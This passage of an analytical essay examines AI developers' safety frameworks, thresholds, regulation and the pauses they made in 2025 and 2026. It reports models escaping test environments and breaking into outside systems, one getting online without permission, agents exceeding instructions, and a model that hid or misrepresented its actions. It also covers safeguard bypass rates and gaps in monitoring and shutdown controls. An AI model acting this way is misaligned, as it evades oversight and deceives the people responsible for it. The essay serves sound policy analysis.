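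Safety engineers call this kind of structured argument, backed by evidence, a safety case. Stelling and colleagues list three common forms for AI: the model lacks the dangerous ability, the safeguards would prevent harm even if it had the ability, or the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful. The first is the simplest, but it stops working as models improve. The others require evidence about how well the safeguards work or how the model behaves, which is harder to get.

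A company can also act before it is sure that a model has reached a threshold. Bengio and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind strengthened the safeguards on new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon. This precaution is sensible because the clearest proof that a model can give such help would be an attack.

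The assessments changed what these companies did, but it is less clear how much safer the models became. Bengio and colleagues say it is often uncertain how well current safeguards prevent harm. In tests, skilled attackers given ten attempts got past safeguards about half the time. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 7%, and an attacker who tried 50 times would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once.

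### The pledge Anthropic dropped

Anthropic published its first framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in September 2023. It grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter controls at each higher level. The May 2025 version allowed Anthropic to deploy or store a model only if the model was far enough from the next threshold, or if it had passed the threshold and Anthropic had put the ASL-3 safeguards in place and checked that the model needed nothing stronger. The policy also included a general commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

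Anthropic removed that commitment when it rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February 2026. The new version lists what the company plans to do whatever its competitors do and, separately, a more demanding set of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it will argue for the recommendations but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The main reason it gives is a collective action problem. If a careful developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research on leading models. Suppose, with invented figures, that a careful company adds 1 percentage point to the yearly chance of a catastrophe and a careless one adds 4. A pause by the careful company removes its 1 point, so it makes the world less safe only if it also pushes the careless company's contribution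 above 5 points. That might happen if the careless company gains the other's customers and has less reason to copy anyone's safeguards.

The argument depends on how strongly competitors would respond to a pause, which the policy doesn't estimate. Anthropic also changed the rule in anticipation of the situation it describes, which it concedes "has not yet arisen".

The old rule had also become hard to apply. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) wrote on its policy page that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold. When a pause depends on a subjective judgement, the people making that judgement are under pressure to find that the model falls just short of the threshold.

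Critics regard the change as a broken promise. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi covers an exchange in which the policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed it among his reasons to question what kind of company Anthropic is. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied by listing sacrifices the company had made for safety, including its support for California's AI law and very strict filtering of biological requests. thezvi accepts that these were sacrifices. But they are weaker evidence than a pledge of what a company will do when it would rather do something else. Anthropic could have made the old pledge conditional on what competitors did when it wrote it in 2023, but it did not.

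In April 2026 Anthropic added a statement that it remains free to pause in any circumstances. Every company has that freedom, so the statement does little to help predict Anthropic's decisions.

Other parts of the new policy are stricter. Anthropic must now publish a Risk Report every three to six months that describes the risk remaining after its safeguards and explains why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. If a report is heavily redacted and covers models that have crossed the threshold for automating AI research, an outside reviewer must see a nearly complete version and publish comments. The company therefore has to explain its assessments more fully than before, but it has fewer obligations to act on them. In most cases, the policy still formally links assessments to decisions but no longer requires the company to act on a given result.

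### What Anthropic's current thresholds trigger

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has four thresholds.

| Threshold | A model reaches it when | What Anthropic plans to do |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | It significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use a potentially catastrophic weapon | Keep ASL-3 safeguards or better, including filters, access controls and rewards for finding weaknesses |
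| Novel chemical and biological weapons | It can replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise need | Extend safeguards at least as strong to more uses, and share likely threats with policymakers |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | People rely on it so heavily that sabotage could plausibly make a later catastrophe much more likely | Report on its abilities, its behaviour, the monitoring and the overall risk |
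| Automated research | It could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or AI has probably doubled the pace of AI progress | Pursue security research, log critical development work, test models' behaviour and publish reviewed Risk Reports |

None of these plans includes stopping. The policy also has no threshold for cyberattacks, although Anthropic doesn't present it as covering every risk the company considers important.

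Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether an assessment is adequate and what happens to the model. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board. Both bodies must approve a Risk Report only when the decision to go ahead rests largely on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the danger other developers already create. This check is useful because that argument would be the easiest one to overuse.

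Employees can also object. At least 200 of them receive the full Risk Report, and employees can report suspected breaches anonymously, including to an executive who doesn't answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. A complaint about that officer can go to a board member. However, an employee who thinks a decision is within the rules but reckless has no formal power to delay it.

The policy covers some models that Anthropic uses only internally. If Anthropic determines that such a model could pose much greater risks of sabotage or automated research than earlier ones, it has 30 days to publish an analysis, and the model may already be in use by then. In the next Risk Report, Anthropic has to review whether the decision still seems reasonable. This fits the idea of learning from experience, but it is a weak defence against a model that could sabotage the company's research during those 30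 days.

### When competitors change the rule

Anthropic still promises to delay development or release in two situations, and both depend on other companies. The promises apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that have crossed the automated research threshold.

In the first situation, Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. Anthropic will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument. Anthropic will match or exceed their overall protection, and delay if it can't. In a third clause, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to adopt a competitor's much better safeguard if the cost is comparable, but doesn't necessarily promise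 to delay.

Neither promise to delay covers a close race in which at least one competitor has weak safeguards, which may well be the usual case. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile article that quotes Amodei at length, reports his view that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's defenders can answer that a lone pause would achieve least in a close race, but that is also when a developer is most tempted to cut corners.

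OpenAI's framework allows the company to "adjust" its safety requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections, according to *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025). OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed. It would also announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

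Without those conditions, one careless release could lower the standard everywhere. Suppose three companies' filters stop 99%, 95% and 80% of dangerous requests. If each company may relax its filter to just above the weakest, the first two could fall to about 81% without breaking any rule. Stelling and colleagues warn about this kind of collective weakening. Anthropic's clauses, by contrast, mostly commit it to matching competitors who are doing better.

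### OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium" risk, as Fortune (2025) reported. In April 2025, version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced this rule with two thresholds. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. The thresholds apply to three areas, including biological and chemical capabilities and cybersecurity. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also has thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, for these two areas.

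The old rule barred the release of a dangerous model until its risk fell to medium, while the new one allows release once the company judges its safeguards sufficient. Whether this weakened the rule depends on those safeguards, and the two rules may have nearly the same effect if the company judges strictly. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the change as a strengthening, with clearer requirements for what counts as minimising a risk.

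According to Fortune, some outside experts praised the clearer risk categories in OpenAI's rewritten Preparedness Framework and its attention to models that copy themselves or evade safeguards, while others had concerns. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a detailed critique, calls the structure more sensible than before and welcomes the coverage of misaligned models inside the company. But it says the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because the sections on safeguards don't specify how confident OpenAI must be that the safeguards work.

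The main weakness seems to be the wording "sufficiently minimise", which leaves most of the decision to whoever judges what is sufficient. The Decoder reports that OpenAI bases its approval decisions on one report about a model's capabilities and another about its safeguards. Publishing both lets outsiders criticise the reasoning, though they may see it only after the decision has been made.

### How small changes of wording move a threshold

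Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The company must publish each new version, with a log of the changes, by the day it takes effect. Publishing the changes is better than making them quietly, because readers can see that some made the policy stricter and others made it looser.

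In May, for example, Anthropic changed its threshold for novel weapons. The February version covered models that could significantly help a moderately resourced team of experts cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The new version covers weapons with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse, but the model must be able to replace one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. A model that made an expert team twice as fast but couldn't replace its best scientist might have crossed the old threshold and not the new one. Anthropic says the new wording follows the threat more closely.

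In July it narrowed the threshold for automated research, which now requires the overall pace of progress to double. The policy defines a doubling as two years' worth of improvement in one. If AI systems normally become 9 times as capable in a year, by some combined measure of computing power and efficiency, a doubled rate would make them 81 times as capable. If progress would have slowed to half its normal speed without automated research, and automated research brings it back to normal, the threshold isn't met, even though the pace is double what it would have been.

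Anthropic reasons that a steady pace should not cross the threshold, because it wants to detect runaway acceleration. This is coherent, but it means that a company could come to depend on AI for half its progress without crossing the threshold. That matters if the main worry is sabotage by those AI systems, a risk that the separate threshold for misaligned models is supposed to address.

A company can also loosen a rule after breaking it. In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its compliance during the policy's first year and admitted several lapses. One set of tests was three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. The next version of the policy extended the interval for a comprehensive assessment from three months to as much as six, because Anthropic said the shorter deadline had led to rushed work. The three-day delay is trivial and the reason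 is believable, but a company that writes its own rules will often find it easier to change a rule than to comply with it.

By November 2026, Anthropic had told US regulators that it had met the automated research threshold, judging by what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, according to a filing quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). A day earlier, in a document released with its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, the company said it did not think that model had met the threshold, though it was somewhat uncertain.

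Zinner points out that both can be true, since one is about a model and the other about the company's research. But under the policy, the duty of outside review and the promises about competitors apply to models that cross the threshold. Anthropic could therefore argue that it has met the threshold but has no model to which they apply. Even if they apply, they require a pause only in the two situations described above.

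The filing was part of Anthropic's preparation to sell shares to the public. Investors can sue over misleading statements in a prospectus, which may give the company a stronger reason to report its position accurately than its own policy does.

### Goals instead of commitments

Alongside the thresholds, Anthropic publishes a list of safety goals called the Frontier Safety Roadmap. It describes them as goals it will grade publicly rather than hard commitments. It also promises to try not to make a goal easier just because it can't reach it.

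Some of the goals are specific enough to test. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records the company's goal of becoming, by January 2027, at least as good at finding ways around its own chemical and biological filters as all the outsiders it rewards for doing so. The company built an automated system and compared the system's results with those of the outsiders who had attacked its biological weapons filters between April and September 2026. It marked the goal complete on 6 October.

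Anthropic graded itself, but its target measures whether a safeguard withstands attack. The US preparedness grants lacked this kind of target and measured whether recipients had held an exercise. An annual outside review of the policy is less demanding because it examines only whether Anthropic followed its main procedures. A company that reported on time could pass even if its filters were poor. Power's criticism of auditing applies directly to this kind of review.

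### Scores for twelve frameworks

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI published scores for twelve companies' frameworks. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave a quotation and a reason for each score. The totals ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

They also calculated what a framework would score if it combined the best practice found in any of the twelve.

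| Part of the framework | Median score | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

A framework combining the companies' best practices would score 54%, three times the median, so a company could improve a great deal by copying its competitors. Governance has the most room for this. Only Anthropic documented an executive responsible for risk in any detail, and seven companies scored nothing for internal audit. Both arrangements are ordinary in banks, and adopting them requires no new science. By contrast, even the combined best practices on risk analysis would score only 39%, which suggests that some of the methods don't exist yet.

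Most companies write in their frameworks that they "may consider" a pause or will act "as appropriate", and often don't make clear who has the final say. A company that commits only to considering a pause can decide against one without breaking that commitment. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks may work better for improving a company's own practice than for helping outsiders hold it to account.

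The scores need some caution because scoring involves judgement and one of the scorers, Siméon Campos, co-wrote the earlier paper that the benchmark comes from. The scorers checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was or whether the company kept it, so a company with careful staff but a vague document would score badly. Anthropic received its 34% before it rewrote its policy in February 2026. The rewrite removed a commitment to pause but added outside review, so its score could now be higher or lower.

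### What the law compels

A law can require a developer to assess its models, disclose its framework, follow that framework, submit to an outside check or withhold a dangerous model. Europe and California have concentrated on the earlier requirements in that list.

The EU's AI Act puts duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose what it calls systemic risks. Stelling and colleagues explain that a company can show compliance by signing a code of practice, which requires it to give the EU's AI Office a risk management framework that meets set criteria. The criteria require the framework to have some substance. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. Article 93 of the Act also allows the Commission to ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, so the law can affect release decisions, although no particular test score forces the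 Commission to act.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that includes how they manage risks from models used internally. A company that violates its framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. This makes a voluntary promise legally binding. But Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation, and $1 million is little compared with what delaying a leading model could cost.

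The fine also gives companies a reason to promise less. If one developer commits to stopping 99% of dangerous requests and another commits to "appropriate" filters, only the first can easily be shown to have broken its commitment. Enforcing only what the company wrote makes this problem worse, though a law can avoid some of it by setting minimum content for the company's policy.

Companies can also separate the document that the law covers from the one that describes their full ambitions. Anthropic's policy refers readers to separate compliance frameworks for laws such as SB 53. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices meet the Californian and European rules, and kept the Preparedness Framework for its wider approach, including practices that go beyond the law. An innocent explanation is that regulators' definitions don't match a company's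 own. But Calvin objected that Anthropic's compliance framework was weaker than its main policy and had no binding provisions on internal use. If companies can be fined only for breaching the compliance document, their stronger promises remain voluntary.

The White House has preferred agreements to statutes. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed an accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). It includes the independent checks that most of the twelve frameworks lacked. Because the accord is voluntary, a company that ignored its auditor would face no penalty beyond embarrassment.

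A federal law could replace some of the state rules. Anthropic drafted a bill that leaked in 2026, and thezvi judged it not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. Calvin argued that it would also have made it extremely hard for the federal government to block a company from developing or deploying a model. The draft shows that a developer can support regulation in general and still resist the power that would most limit its own decisions, though thezvi found some of its provisions stronger than a rival bill's.

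Amodei has since proposed a rule with a firmer trigger. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, sets out principles for AI legislation, including a waiting period before a new model may help build its successors. According to Freedom Bunker, Anthropic already makes its most advanced new models wait 14 days, with an exception for safety research, and Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend.

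A waiting period applies whatever the tests find, so a company gains nothing by scoring a model just below a threshold. Compliance would be simple to check, as with the patching deadlines for US agencies, if the regulator had reliable dates. But 90 days may be wasted on a harmless model and too short for a dangerous one, unless the agency uses its power to extend the period. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that the plan would give the regulator too much power and let established companies write rules that keep others out.

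### Evaluators inside the company

When a rule depends on a company's judgement, someone outside the company needs to check that judgement. In 2026, for example, Anthropic gave the non-profit METR, which measures what AI systems can do, access to internal data and a private version of its August Risk Report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models in use on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it disagreed with Anthropic about whether they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, which METR thought plausible.

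METR could examine only what Anthropic allowed, and Anthropic could remove non-public information from the published review. METR was free to disclose that material had been removed and whether its conclusions relied on it. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who admits that the company removed a lot and that this makes METR's work harder to check. He argues that the details would have helped others speed up their own research. That could be true, but a company hiding something embarrassing would say the same, so readers have to rely on METR's statement about what the redactions affected.

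Anthropic has separately committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company over a longer period. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to do the same. These evaluators could watch a decision being made, which auditors of the US response plans never could, and might see a draft assessment before anyone softened it. Their value will depend on details such as who pays them, who can dismiss them and whether they may publish a disagreement without the company's consent. Anthropic's rules for reviewers of its Risk Reports already exclude anyone with a financial interest in the company and require the Trust to approve each reviewer. Under those rules, reviewers have the right to criticise a decision in public but not to stop it.

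## What AI developers did after their assessments in 2025 and 2026

The frameworks leave so much to the companies' judgement that the decisions Anthropic and OpenAI have made since 2025 are better evidence than the frameworks of whether their assessments matter. Optimists say companies have held back valuable products because of their own test results. Sceptics answer that incidents caused the largest stops, that companies usually responded to worrying test results by releasing the product with extra safeguards, and that nearly everything known about these decisions comes from the companies.

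The table below gives each company's own explanation for its main decisions, along with other causes that could have led to the same result.

| Decision | The company's explanation | Did its framework prescribe this? | Length and known cost | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic gives Claude Opus 4 stricter safeguards (May 2025) | It could not rule out dangerous help with weapons | Yes | Release went ahead | None obvious |
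| OpenAI rates models "High" in biology (July 2025) and cyber (February 2026) | Precaution | Yes | Releases went ahead | None obvious |
| Anthropic holds back Claude Mythos (2026) | Too dangerous for the public | Apparently not | February to June; part of its lead | Limited computing capacity |
| OpenAI pauses some training (August 2026) | A break-in by its models, and signs that GPT-6 Astra might be "Critical" in cyber | In part | Two weeks | The break-in alone |
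| OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra with its strongest cyber features restricted (September 2026) | Possible "Critical" ability | Yes, but OpenAI judged which safeguards were enough | About a month after its first warning | The break-in |
| OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models (September 2026) | A model in training got online without permission | No threshold involved | 11 days; a "real" competitive cost | Reports of other incidents |
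| OpenAI drops the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results on honesty and staying within its authority | OpenAI applied its own release standard | Next version came out on 17 November | Incidents, politics, a lawsuit |
| Anthropic delays training its next model (disclosed October 2026) | Security and alignment fell short of a new standard | No | At least six weeks | Incidents, share sale, limited capacity |
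| Anthropic postpones some releases and limits internal use of one model (disclosed November 2026) | Filters, monitoring and controls needed work | In part | Not stated | Incidents |

### Findings that ended in a release

The earliest decisions followed the frameworks most closely. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. Also as a precaution, OpenAI treated a model as "High" in biology in July 2025 and treated one as "High" in cybersecurity for the first time in February 2026.

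In each case the framework had fixed the response in advance, so the assessment probably caused it. But all of these products went on sale, so these cases don't show whether the companies would have accepted a long delay. A developer that expects a model to cross a threshold can build the filters during training, so the assessment can change the product without delaying its release.

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described preliminary evidence that GPT-6 Astra might reach "Critical" in cybersecurity, a level that calls for safeguards even during development. OpenAI released the model in September but reserved its strongest cyber features for a small group of testers. The finding clearly limited what most customers could do with the model, but OpenAI still sold the rest of it about a month after its first public warning.

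Acting on a bad assessment costs a company much less if it restricts only one set of features, because it keeps most of its revenue. The restriction works only if unauthorised people are kept out. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical Tech Trenches article about Anthropic's safety announcements, reports that the company called Claude Mythos too dangerous for the public in April 2026 and that an unauthorised group got access to it the same day.

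Of the models in the table, Anthropic held Mythos back the longest. Tech Trenches quotes an October post in which Amodei wrote that the company had held it back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If so, the delay was a large sacrifice, and no rule seems to have required it, since Anthropic had dropped its general pledge that February.

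But Amodei gave this estimate months later, while defending Anthropic's record. Selected organisations had also been using a preview version since April, so for part of that time Anthropic was limiting access rather than withholding the model entirely. A company that is short of computing power has another reason to limit who can use a new model, and outsiders cannot distinguish that motive from concern about risk.

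### Stops that followed incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI said in August that it had paused some of its training for two weeks. In its August article, it cited both the break-in and the evidence about Astra as signs of growing risk, so outsiders can't tell how much each contributed to the pause. The framework's rule on "Critical" models could have justified part of the pause. However, the break-in showed that OpenAI's existing safeguards had failed, while a test of Astra's abilities could show only that it needed good ones.

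OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after an internal system gained limited access to the internet, according to Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean* (2026). NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) instead reported at the time that the pause came after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorisation. In both accounts, OpenAI was reacting to something its models had done, not to a capability threshold.

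Incidents have this effect because managers can't dispute a break-in at another company the way they can dispute whether a test score means that a model would misbehave in the real world. That company's owners and customers also want to know what will be done about the break-in.

OpenAI described its changes in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news summary of that document, the company rebuilt its research systems after the July break-in so that the environments for training its leading models have no live internet connection. It also built a control that can cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reported that in September the company had introduced software meant to flag unusual behaviour within 15 minutes.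 If both systems cover the same job, a model could act for more than 15 minutes, plus the time staff need to decide, before anyone stopped it.

OpenAI's August article had a section on securing its research environments, but the next escape came about a month later. That work was either unfinished or inadequate. The August pause changed what OpenAI did but did not solve the problem that had prompted it.

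In July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. It later tightened its rules for evaluations and temporarily suspended some of the tests that gave models internet access, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). This response was narrower than OpenAI's and targeted the kind of testing that had gone wrong.

### A model that failed its release tests

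The best evidence that an assessment can hold back a product is OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had planned to add the model to ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex, in October, but said on 28 September that it would not. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told reporters that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to NPR. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, but OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour.

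Asianet Newsable, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that GPT-6.1 Astra hid or misrepresented what it had done more often than earlier versions did. According to the same report, it also took actions and used outside tools without asking the user for permission. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, also reported that the model failed tests of honesty.

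A named executive therefore linked specific findings to a specific decision, and very few of the US response plans had such a link. The rule she applied is harder to identify. The findings were about how the model behaved, but the main thresholds in OpenAI's framework concern dangerous abilities. In the remarks quoted, Jain doesn't say how strict the standard was, so outsiders cannot check whether earlier models had to meet the same one.

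The press variously called the decision a delay, a cancellation and a shelving. OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 but planned to keep training the underlying model for later versions of GPT-6. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to Exame. If GPT-6.1 had come out in October, customers would have had an improved model 17 to 47 days sooner. They could keep using GPT-6 Astra in the meantime, so OpenAI lost only whatever extra business the better model would have brought in.

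Outside pressure could also explain the decision. OpenAI's most advanced training was still on hold because of the September incident. Its president was due at the White House the next day, and a Senate subcommittee had scheduled a hearing on rogue AI agents for later that week. Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety checks. Releasing a model known to exceed its instructions would have been especially embarrassing that month.

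The tests and the pressure probably both influenced OpenAI's decision. After a summer of break-ins, the company had good reason to check closely whether a model stayed within its authority, and the tests showed that this model did so less reliably than its predecessors. Without the break-ins, OpenAI might have released the same model with a warning. Comparing the test results for GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 would help show whether the later model behaved better or was only held to a lower standard.

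### What Anthropic postponed

Press accounts disagree about whether the delay Anthropic announced on 30 November applied to a model's release or its training. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) said the company was pausing the release of its latest model for six weeks. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* and KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* said it was delaying training.

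*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's essay as saying that Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model "by at least six weeks, from November to January". Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, when it learns patterns from a very large body of data. Anthropic had not begun to train this model, so it could not have released it in November.

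The confusion arose because the essay also describes two other decisions, which Johnson quotes. Anthropic postponed the general release of some new models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the automatic filters for harmful requests. It also limited its staff's use of one model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls. UA.News' *Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks* lists the three decisions separately, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* also distinguishes the training delay from the postponed releases.

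The postponed releases are the clearest case of an assessment changing one of Anthropic's decisions. Amodei writes that the company found its classifiers below the standard that more capable models require. He doesn't name the models or give dates in the quoted passage, so outsiders can't calculate the cost of the postponement. Anthropic still released new versions of Claude Fable and Claude Mythos on 9 November, so the pause did not cover every release.

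Anthropic delayed training after it raised its standard of security and alignment and judged that it did not yet meet the new one. Its published policy did not require the delay, because its promises to delay do not cover most close races, and this race was close. In November, Zvi wrote in *AI #195* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Claude Fable 5.2 on one index of capabilities. Anthropic deserves credit for going beyond its policy, but the policy is therefore a poor guide to what the company will do next time. Amodei says Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, and the company decides what counts as satisfactory.

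Anthropic had already disclosed the delay on 26 October, in the documents for its share sale. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* reports that, according to the filing, the delay lasted more than a month and was needed to protect the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) from theft. The essay added alignment as a reason. Because Anthropic disclosed the delay in October, it can't have been a response to the shares' performance after trading began on 19 November, or to press reports later that month about worried employees.

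The summer's incidents are harder to rule out as an influence on the delay. Amodei states that no safety or security incident, or credible concern about one, caused it, but the same October filing disclosed that four Anthropic models had reached outside computer systems during tests. Both statements can be true, because protecting weights from theft is a different problem from keeping a model inside its test environment. Still, the incidents may have made the company's leaders more willing to demand a higher standard, even if no single incident caused the delay.

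A shortage of computing power is another possible explanation. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion and thinks it will need more. A developer short of computing power might be glad to postpone a large training run. But this is speculation, and the security work Anthropic has described fits the company's own explanation better.

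Amodei calls six weeks a very substantial delay in a race this close. A company three months ahead would lose nearly half its lead in six weeks, compared with about an eighth in a pause as long as OpenAI's 11 days. The true loss may be smaller, because Anthropic has continued research on a reduced scale and any rivals that also pause lose time too. In an essay published the same day as Amodei's, OpenAI said its September pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*.

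A public delay also benefits the company. Amodei writes in his essay that many people have joined Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says other companies then take more interest in that practice, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. This is his stated strategy for spreading good practice, so the benefits do not make the delay insincere, but they do offset some of what the company lost by waiting. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors judged the delay.

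### Incidents or assessments?

Anthropic had the two longest delays in the table. It attributed one to the danger of Mythos and explicitly denied that an incident had caused the other. OpenAI's September pause was much shorter but broader, because it stopped training and evaluation for all the company's most capable models. The claim that incidents caused the largest stops is therefore correct if size means breadth but not, if Anthropic's account is accurate, if it means length.

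The timing fits the sceptics' view better. Every halt or delay to training in the table came after the July break-in at Hugging Face. Before that, worrying assessments led to safeguards and restricted access, and Mythos was the only model either company is known to have held back for months. Models also became more capable during 2026, so assessment results may have become more worrying. But a gradual rise in capability doesn't easily explain why so many halts and delays came within five months.

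An incident can raise the standard that later assessments apply, so the distinction between incidents and assessments is partly artificial. OpenAI now asks for stronger evidence during training that a model behaves as intended, and Anthropic raised its requirements for the next generation of models. A model that would have passed in June might fail in November with the same scores. In the public-health budgets, emergencies mostly released money for a particular disease, but the AI incidents may also have changed how companies act on the next test result.

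Developers' responses also seem to depend on what an assessment measured. When an assessment found that a model had a dangerous ability, the developer usually released it with safeguards, as the frameworks prescribe. Developers delayed GPT-6.1 Astra, some Anthropic launches and Anthropic's next training run after finding that safeguards were too weak or that a model misbehaved. This is because a company can add a filter to a model that gives out dangerous information about viruses, but needs time to develop a remedy if the filter fails or the model misreports its own actions. Mythos doesn't fit this pattern, and the other cases are few, so the pattern may not last.

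The frameworks may concentrate on the wrong part of the assessment. Their most detailed thresholds cover a model's abilities, but the tests that recently stopped a release measured honesty and obedience to instructions. OpenAI could make its decisions easier to predict by publishing the score on those tests at which it would hold a model back.

### Staff and computing power

Moving staff is stronger evidence of changed priorities than announcing a new process, because it slows the work they leave. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers in August. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that by the end of November the company had also moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the teams that train its models and run them for users. It was moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders.

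These figures should not be added together, because some people may appear in more than one. They also don't show how long the transfers will last. A specialist who works on security for six weeks before returning to training models helps meet one deadline, while a permanent move changes what the company can do every year. The figures would be more useful if Anthropic also published the total number of people working on safety and repeated the count in six months.

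Anthropic also says it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Like DHS's count of security measures at chemical plants, this total does not measure how much harder the company is to attack, because one serious flaw may matter more than thousands of trivial ones. The restricted computing clusters that Anthropic has set up for its most sensitive models are probably more important, since they limit how a thief could reach the weights.

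*Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety work. The version of the prospectus that Wang and Soni reviewed did not disclose how much the company spends on safety. In it, the company called safety work "resource-intensive" and said that limited funds had to cover safety, staff and computing power. However, money is not very scarce, and chips and skilled people are harder to get quickly. By Zvi's reading, the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it.

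The 6 per cent figure covers only research computing, and Anthropic chose both the week and the definition of safety work. It is still a useful baseline because the sample week came before most of the staff moves and the training delay. If the company published the same figure for a week in January, readers could see whether it had matched its raised standard with resources.

They would need the total as well as the share. Suppose research computing grows by half, from 100 units to 150, and the share for safety rises from 6% to 8%. Computing for safety then doubles from 6 units to 12, while computing for all other research grows from 94 to 138. Safety grows faster in proportion, but it gains only 6 units and other research gains 44. Whether the increase for safety is enough depends on how much safety work each new advance requires, which the share doesn't measure.

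### What employees told Axios

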